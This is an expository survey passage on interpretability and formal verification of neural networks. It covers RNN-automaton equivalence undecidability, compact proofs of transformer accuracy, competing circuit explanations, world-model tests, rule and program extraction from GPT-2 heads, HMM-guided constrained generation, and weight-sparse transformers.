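*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) studied recurrent networks with a single layer of ReLU units, rational weights and unlimited precision. It proved that no algorithm can always decide whether two such networks agree completely, meaning that they give every string the same probability. No algorithm can always find the smallest equivalent network either.

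Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the result to comparisons with automata. Their proof goes as follows:

1. Take any computer program and build a recurrent network that carries out one step of it for each letter a that the network reads.
2. While the program is running, let the network give a probability of 1/2 to another a and 1/2 to the end of the string. A string of n a's then has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.
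3. If the program halts, let the network's predictions change.
4. Compare the network with a one-state automaton that always gives 1/2 to another a and 1/2 to stopping.

The network and the automaton agree on every string exactly when the program never halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether a network and an automaton always agree. Nor can any algorithm always compute a distance between them, because a distance of zero would mean that they agree.

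Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether an algorithm can always decide if a DFA accepts exactly the strings that a network scores above a cut-off. Their own results seem to imply that none can for these networks. They show that no algorithm can always decide whether any string scores above the cut-off, which is the same as deciding whether the network matches a DFA that rejects everything. They also leave open whether equivalence is undecidable for sigmoid units.

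### How much the hardness results matter in practice

The undecidability proofs need unlimited precision because the network stores the program's memory in the digits of a single number. A thousand bits of memory need a thousand digits in base 4. On a real computer, a network with 100 state units of 32 bits each has at most 2³²⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁶³) state vectors, so it is a finite automaton in principle. We could therefore decide in principle whether it matches a given DFA, but listing that many states is impossible in practice.

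Limiting the length of the strings also removes the undecidability. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that the comparison is then EXP-hard, meaning that it takes exponential time in the worst case. But their proof uses a one-letter alphabet, which has only one string of each length, so the time is exponential only in the number of digits needed to write the length limit.

They also found a version of the problem that an algorithm can always solve. Suppose the network's probabilities and the automaton's each add up to 1 over all strings, and we want to know whether they differ by more than 0.01 on any string. We can compare them on strings in order of length until both models have assigned at least 99% of their total probability. Every remaining string has a probability of at most 0.01 in each model, so the two can't differ by more than 0.01 there. But this may take an extremely long time, and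 we learn little about long strings, whose probabilities are nearly always below 0.01.

This approximate comparison is NP-hard when string length is limited, even for networks that need only two bits for each weight and unit, so finite precision doesn't make it easy. The proof uses a trivial network, which assigns each string a probability that depends only on its length. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which can follow many paths for the same string. The probabilistic DFAs that Weiss and colleagues extract follow only one path per string, so the proof does not apply to them.

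### Proofs about one small transformer

Worst-case results don't rule out proofs about particular networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. The transformers had one layer, one attention head and no feedforward network. On average they were right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible inputs.

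Here the natural description is a program that returns the largest number, so the network's accuracy is also the program's fidelity. Gross and colleagues wanted a guaranteed lower limit on this figure without running the network on every input. Each of their proofs consists of a calculation of the limit from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the calculated limit never exceeds the true accuracy. Since the calculation is by far the longer part, they measured a proof's length by counting its arithmetic operations.

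The proofs rely on an explanation of how the networks work. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so most of its attention goes to the largest. It then copies what it attends to. Removing the effect of the numbers' positions on attention left average accuracy practically unchanged.

One proof uses the fact that attention only mixes the contributions of the numbers it reads. For the input 10, 50, 20, 30, the proof considers simpler inputs that keep 50 as the largest number and 30 at the end but contain at most one other value, such as 10, 50, 10, 30. If the network is right on all the simpler versions, it must be right on the original. This "cubic" proof considers roughly 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴, and it calculates the network's internal tables once instead of running the network on each input. If the network fails on any simpler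 version, the proof counts the original as wrong, even though the network may get it right.

Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Since attention depends mostly on a number's size, a proof can group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them. It can also replace the table of attention scores with a much simpler one and bound the error. The table gives averages over the 151 networks. "Unexplained dimensions" is the number of values we would still need to fully describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were true.

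| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,384 |
| Sub-cubic | 2.1 million | 70.2% | 8,192 |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 4.2 million | 67.5% | 4,096 |
| Sub-cubic, without a correction for related errors | 2.1 million | 34.9% | 8,192 |

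The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. Cutting the operations by a further factor of sixteen loses another 25 points.

The last row shows how a proof's own assumptions can lower the accuracy it guarantees. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. A proof that considers the parts separately must allow for the first adding 0 while the second subtracts 10, so it can only guarantee a total of at least −10. The correction shifts the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst case of each. This doubles the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

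The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. If the explanation fit perfectly, attention scores would depend only on the size of the number attended to. In the trained networks, this pattern was on average 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for networks where this ratio was larger. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in guarantees between networks.

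Michaud and colleagues' proof about the extracted adder covers only the Python program, whereas these proofs cover the network itself. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to evaluate explanations found by any method. Only a proof that is short and gives a tight guarantee shows that the explanation captures much of what the network does. Running every input gives the best guarantee but explains nothing, and a short proof with a poor guarantee is no better.

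Gross and colleagues found that small errors become a serious problem over several steps. When they simplified four matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a network. Their transformers also lacked feedforward networks and layer normalisation, which are standard in language models.

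### Two accounts of group multiplication

Proofs of this kind have also played a part in a dispute about how networks multiply elements of a group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both.

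*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that networks trained to combine two operations turn each operation into a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. The network then outputs the operation whose matrix best fits the product. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues) studied networks with one hidden layer on the same kind of task and reported a different algorithm, in which the network sorts the operations into equal-sized blocks, called cosets, and combines information about which blocks the two inputs belong to.

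A simple example of the second idea is to follow one object at a time. If the first rearrangement moves the object in place 3 to place 2, and the second moves the object in place 2 to place 5, the combined rearrangement moves the object in place 3 to place 5. Only 24 of the 120 rearrangements do this, and a few more facts of the same kind are enough to identify the combined rearrangement.

The same unit can fit both accounts. We can write a rearrangement as a 5 × 5 matrix of 0s and 1s, where a 1 in column 3 and row 5 means that the object in place 3 moves to place 5. That entry is 1 for exactly the 24 rearrangements in one block, so a unit that responds to these 24 could be described as either a matrix entry or a block detector. Finding such units in a network therefore doesn't show which algorithm it uses.

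In 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to unify the two accounts and verify the result with a compact proof. They found structure that the earlier studies had missed. For example, the networks approximately respect the symmetry of the group in each input. Using their explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

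This is a good reason to prefer the later account, but it doesn't prove that the earlier ones were false. An explanation can be correct and still leave out details that a proof needs. More than half of the networks also fell short of the 95% guarantee, so they may work differently, or the proof may give too low a guarantee for them.

### When several explanations fit

Even when every unit in a network is fully known, there may be more than one explanation of how the network works. For example, a network can compute exclusive or with two ReLU units, whose totals are x + y and x + y − 1. It subtracts twice the second unit's output from the first's and outputs "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

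| x | y | First unit | Second unit | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

In an arithmetical explanation, the first unit counts the 1s, and the second corrects the count when there are two. In a logical explanation, the first unit is above 0 when x OR y is true, the second is above 0 when x AND y is true, and the network answers "yes" when only the OR is true.

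Researchers often test an explanation by replacing a unit's value with its value from another input. That test can't distinguish the two explanations here because they predict the same answer for all six combinations of the first unit's value (0, 1 or 2) and the second's (0 or 1).

Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained very small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation, which is possible only at that size. They tried both of the usual strategies. The first is to find a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour (a circuit) and then interpret it. The second is to start with a possible algorithm and look for places where the network might carry it out.

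Several circuits could reproduce the same network behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network, and a single algorithm could match several parts of it.

It isn't clear how much this matters. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network, even if others would do equally well. That seems reasonable for the small network above, where the two explanations are nearly translations of each other. It is less satisfactory when the explanations imply different behaviour on new inputs.

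### When two explanations count as the same

To count rival explanations, we need to know when two of them are really different. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so they approximate the comparison:

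1. Take two networks that do the same task, and find the parts of each that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Alter those parts to make variants. Each variant should still use its original network's method.
3. Compare internal vectors, and check whether a network is closer to its own variant or to the other network. Vectors count as close if a linear transformation can turn one set into the other.
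4. Repeat this many times. If a network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0. If it is equally often closer to the other network, the score is 1.

They first tested the score, called congruity, on networks whose methods they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 once. They wrote six RASP programs for it, four that sort the list and two that count to find duplicates. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it, all at least 96% accurate.

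Pairs of networks from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. All six programs compute the same function, so testing their outputs could not have told them apart, but the internal vectors differed by method.

Sun and Toneva then compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier studies had found that models within each family used the same circuit, but the two families used different ones. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain.

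The score can show that two networks probably share a method even if nobody knows what that method is. In principle, someone could also compile an extracted RASP program into a transformer and compare that transformer with the original network. But the test depends on correctly identifying the parts that don't matter. If a variant has accidentally changed the network's method, the comparison no longer reliably shows whether the two networks share a method.

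### Whether a model keeps track of states

When a task's automaton is known, the Myhill-Nerode theorem provides a way to test a network's states without comparing internal vectors. The theorem, which also underlies the rows of the table in L*, states that two strings lead to the same state of the smallest DFA if and only if no suffix is acceptable after one but not the other.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this into two tests for models that predict the next symbol:

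- The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state. The model should allow the same continuations after both.
- The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states. The model should allow the continuations that are legal after one and illegal after the other only where they are legal.

The continuations can be several symbols long, which matters because different states often allow the same next symbol. In the language of strings without 000, for example, either symbol can follow both 1 and 10, but 00 can follow 1 and not 10. A model that confuses the states reached by these two strings can predict the next symbol correctly after both and still make a mistake on the symbol after that.

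In one experiment, researchers trained transformers on taxi journeys in New York City, each written as a starting point, a destination and the turns between them. The models never received a map, but the street network defines an automaton whose states are intersections and whose symbols are turns. A model that had learned the map would allow the same routes from an intersection to a destination, however the taxi had reached that intersection.

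The models trained on direct routes did badly on the compression and distinction tests, although by the usual standards there was good evidence that they had learned the map. They almost always predicted legal turns, and a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, could usually identify the intersection the taxi had reached. When the researchers reconstructed the map that best fitted a model's routes, it included streets that don't exist, some of them in physically impossible positions.

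The faults also had practical consequences. The researchers simulated detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with another legal one. The models trained on direct routes then failed to reach the destination much more often. Models trained on random walks through the city did better on the distinction test and handled detours better, probably because their training included many more ways of reaching each intersection.

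These tests use only a model's outputs, so passing them would not show how the model stores its states. They address Kolen's objection that similar situations can lead to different behaviour later, because they compare what the model does over several further steps. They also require the correct automaton in advance, which is available for city streets and board games but not for most tasks people use language models for.

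## How extraction fares as networks grow

The table compares the main methods, with one demanding case for each. The fidelity figures come from different tasks and test sets, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Network | Input | Size of result | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-of-N rules | About 3,000 links | 57 letters of DNA | 9 rules | 99% reported, on training examples |
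| TREPAN | 20 networks, 10,800 weights in all | Features of telephone lines | Tree with about 26 conditions | 89% |
| ECLAIRE | 5 hidden layers, 248 units | 50 particle measurements | 1,485 rules | 95% |
| Fixed grid | 2 layers of 500 units | 3 symbols | Over 1,200 states, unfinished | Covers almost no ten-symbol strings |
| L* with a partition | 2 layers of 500 units | 3 symbols | 10 states | 99.9% |
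| L* with a tolerance | 2-layer LSTM | 60 symbols | 5,000 states, unfinished | 41% on the likeliest next symbol |
| MIPS | 7 state units | Bits or whole numbers | Short Python program | 100% on test examples, after rounding |
| Transformer Programs | Specially designed transformers | Up to 16 symbols | 160 to 892 lines | 100% by design |
| D-RASP | 4 layers | Up to 150 symbols | 3 lines | At least 90% |
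| Translation by a language model | 20,486 weights, 815 of them nonzero | Breakout positions | Python program | 100% of 49,189 positions |

### What limits each method

The number of units is the main obstacle for a fixed grid. L* is limited instead by the number of states and the size of the alphabet, because its table needs a row for every combination of state and symbol. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words). For a DFA with 1,000 states and that vocabulary as its alphabet, the table would need more than 50 million rows.

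Depth limits the methods that translate a network layer by layer. A D-RASP program for a network with four layers of four heads each starts with 20,000 variables. By the same rule, a program for the 12 layers of 12 heads in the smallest GPT-2 would start with about 2 × 10¹⁷ variables.

Irregular behaviour can defeat any of these methods, even on a small network, as it did with the LSTM for email addresses.

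A large network can be easier to describe than a small one. For example, a network with a billion weights that always answers "yes" can be described in one line. Size matters mostly because larger networks can learn more complicated functions, and a language model trained on ordinary text has a very complicated function to learn.

### N-gram rules

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested how often n-gram rules based on counts from the training text predict the same next token as a transformer.

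Each rule looks at up to seven of the latest tokens and keeps each one, drops it or treats it as a wildcard. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those three words in the training text. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third treats "tired" as a wildcard and counts what followed "the", any one token, and then "dog". If "the dog" occurs 200 times and "barked" follows it 30 times, the second rule gives "barked" a probability of 0.15.

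For every prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether both gave the highest probability to the same token. Nguyen tested a transformer with 160 million weights trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and one with 1.4 billion weights trained on Wikipedia.

| Rules available | Match on TinyStories | Match on Wikipedia |
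|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or wildcard | 79% | 68% |
| Keep or drop | 71% | 59% |
| Keep only an unbroken run of the latest tokens | 65% | 53% |
| One fixed rule: use the longest such run found in the training text | 57% | 44% |

Only the last row measures the fidelity of a program that someone could run without the transformer. In the other rows, the choice of rule depends on the transformer's own output, so Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations. With hundreds of rules to choose from, some will also match the transformer's top token by luck. Nguyen therefore measured the distance between the rule's and the transformer's full sets of probabilities, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. On TinyStories, the average distance fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so the longer rules do fit better, though not closely.

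Larger transformers were no harder to describe in this way. Among models with 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion weights, the best match on TinyStories stayed between 79% and 80%, while the models' own accuracy rose from 63% to 67%. But the description is bulky, because the counts for each sequence length can take up as many rows as the training text has tokens. TinyStories has 480 million tokens, three times the number of weights in the smallest model.

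### Rules for attention features

N-gram rules ignore the inside of the network. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derive rules from the weights of the smallest GPT-2. They first train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. The rules state when an attention head activates a feature in its output:

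| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Skip-gram | The feature is active on "then" if "If" came earlier. |
| Absence | The feature is active on "com" after "://", unless "twitter" also came earlier. |
| Counting | The feature tends to be more active when "games" has occurred several times. |

The absence rule works because a head divides a fixed total of attention among tokens. The token "twitter" receives more attention than "://" and contributes nothing to the feature. Someone who reads only texts that activate the feature would probably miss this rule, because those texts rarely contain "twitter".

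To find skip-gram rules, the method takes the 100 earlier-token features that contribute most to the output feature. It pairs each with the 100 current-token features that attend to it most strongly, then ranks the 10,000 pairs by their weights or by their measured effect. About 100 pairs were enough to describe most features well. Higher layers needed more rules and had lower scores. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer also had absence rules.

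The test was fairly lenient because the rules only had to separate a feature's strongest examples from randomly chosen text, which seldom includes near misses such as a Twitter address. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes false alarms look rarer than they are. A full set would have about 29 million rules (144 heads, 2,048 features per head and 100 rules per feature), and it would still leave out the feedforward networks.

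### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, describe whole attention heads instead of features. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4 with examples of a head's attention patterns and asked for a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models, the largest with 3 billion weights, and then assigned each head the best-fitting program from the whole collection.

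Their score divides the attention that the program and the head have in common by the total that either assigns. The main results give averages of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. These scores can be misleading. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the first token and 20% on the previous one. A program that always attends to the first token scores 0.8 / (1 + 0.2), or 67%, yet it misses all of the head's attention to the previous token. Programs of roughly this kind were the best fit for many GPT-2 heads.

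A better test is to replace attention heads in the model with the programs. Hayes and colleagues did this, starting with the heads that the programs fit best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity (higher means worse predictions) by as little as 16%, and question-answering scores held up until 30% to 40% of heads were replaced. However, deleting the heads did about as well on the questions until roughly half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were removed, so the programs' advantage beyond that point is the more convincing evidence. A program also supplies only the attention pattern, while the network's own weights still determine what information the head copies.

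### Hidden Markov models that steer a language model

Some extracted descriptions are useful even though nobody can read them. A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a kind of weighted automaton. At each step it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, which determines the probabilities of the next token and of the next state. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, use one to make a language model obey constraints. Their system, Ctrl-G, has three steps:

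1. Sample 5 million texts from the language model and fit an HMM to them.
2. Write the constraint as a DFA. To require the phrase "gets cold", three states are enough: not started, just read "gets", and phrase found.
3. Before each token, multiply the language model's probability for every candidate by the HMM's estimate that the finished text will satisfy the constraint. Then rescale the results to add up to 1.

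Suppose the language model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and "a" 0.4, and the HMM estimates a 10% chance of meeting the constraint after "the" and 30% after "a". Multiplying these gives 0.06 for "the" and 0.12 for "a", so "a" is now twice as likely as "the".

The language model can't practically calculate those chances because it would have to consider every possible continuation. With an HMM, software only has to track the hidden state and the DFA's state, so it can add up the probabilities of the continuations efficiently. The DFA guarantees that the text meets the constraint by ruling out any token that would make this impossible. A poor HMM would make the text more awkward but would not break the constraint.

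For a language model with 7 billion weights, the HMM had 32,768 states and about 2 billion probabilities. Ctrl-G met every constraint. When it inserted text into stories, 79% of the insertions met the constraints and got a good rating from human judges, compared with 24% for GPT-4, then a leading model. For story continuations, the figures were 92% and 56%, although judges rated GPT-4's prose slightly higher.

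Later work has tried smaller and more specialised HMMs. *Norm-Q* (2025) compresses HMMs, including one with 4,096 states and 223 million probabilities for GPT-2 Large. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses an HMM to guide a model's reasoning during training on mathematics. It fits the HMM only to the model's answers to the training problems and reports that this overfitting improves control. A narrow part of a model's behaviour may therefore be easier to imitate than the whole.

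### Removing layer normalisation

Another option is to change the transformer to make extraction easier. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the divisor in layer normalisation with a constant in all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion weights. Huang and colleagues cite this result in support of D-RASP.

Removing every normalisation step at once ruins the model, so the researchers removed them one at a time and retrained briefly after each. An extra penalty during training kept the vectors at different positions similar in scale. The whole process took 300 to 800 training steps. The table gives the loss on varied text, after the researchers had filtered out sequences with tokens that never appeared in the retraining data:

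| Model | Original loss | Loss without normalisation | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.876 | 9% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.635 | 10% |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.516 | 8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.399 | 3% |

Without the filter, the average loss of the altered GPT-2 XL was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model. Its median loss hardly changed, so a few sequences caused almost all of the increase. The altered model is safe to study on ordinary text but can fail badly on unusual input.

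Removing normalisation eliminated the error in one common analysis, which estimates how much each attention head contributes directly to the output. In the original GPT-2 Small, these estimates were off by about half on average. A second common method did not improve, and removing normalisation does not reduce the 2 × 10¹⁷ variables. Baroni and colleagues also warn that the altered models are similar inside to the originals but not identical.

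### Training with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI reduced the number of connections instead. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

They trained the models on Python code and devised 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss low, by fixing the removed parts at their average values. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from ordinary transformers with similar overall performance.

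One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it implements the program "find the opening mark and output the same kind". One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

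Another circuit, with seven nodes and four connections, decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The circuit should therefore fail on long nested lists. The full model did fail on them, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. This correct prediction is stronger evidence for the circuit than agreement on the original task, because the researchers had not used these failures to find the circuit.

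These circuits are still small parts of their models. Gao and colleagues chose three for close study because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The description of the bracket circuit leaves out most of the 283 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They can link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, but the results are preliminary.

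*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

### Could a language model have a short program?

The main argument against a short program is that the training data are too varied. A program that reproduces what a model has learned must contain that information. Suppose a model has learned the birth years of a million people, each equally likely to be any of 100 years. Any program that records them needs about 6.6 million bits, or some 800,000 characters. Language models have learned many facts of this kind, as well as countless irregularities of grammar and style. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform even some individual tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple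 description".

The counterargument is that a model can contain short programs even if the whole model is not one. Examples include the induction head and the circuit for quotation marks. Huang and colleagues extracted the induction head as code from small transformers, and it also occurs in ordinary language models. The same few lines of code work whatever the words are, so varied training data are no obstacle and may even favour a general procedure.

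These positions are compatible, since a program can combine a few short procedures with an enormous table of facts. The remaining disagreement is over how much of a model's behaviour the short procedures explain, and whether they can be separated from the rest of the model. So far the evidence comes mostly from tasks that researchers picked because they expected a simple answer. Even in the sparse models, some nodes in a circuit also respond to other things in ordinary text. The absence rules in GPT-2 suggest that a simple rule may also come with many exceptions.

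The case against a short program for a whole language model therefore seems strong. There is good evidence that short programs can describe parts of a model, but it comes from only a few examples. D-RASP has not yet been able to add any from current models, partly because it assumes GPT-2's way of representing positions, which most newer language models have replaced.
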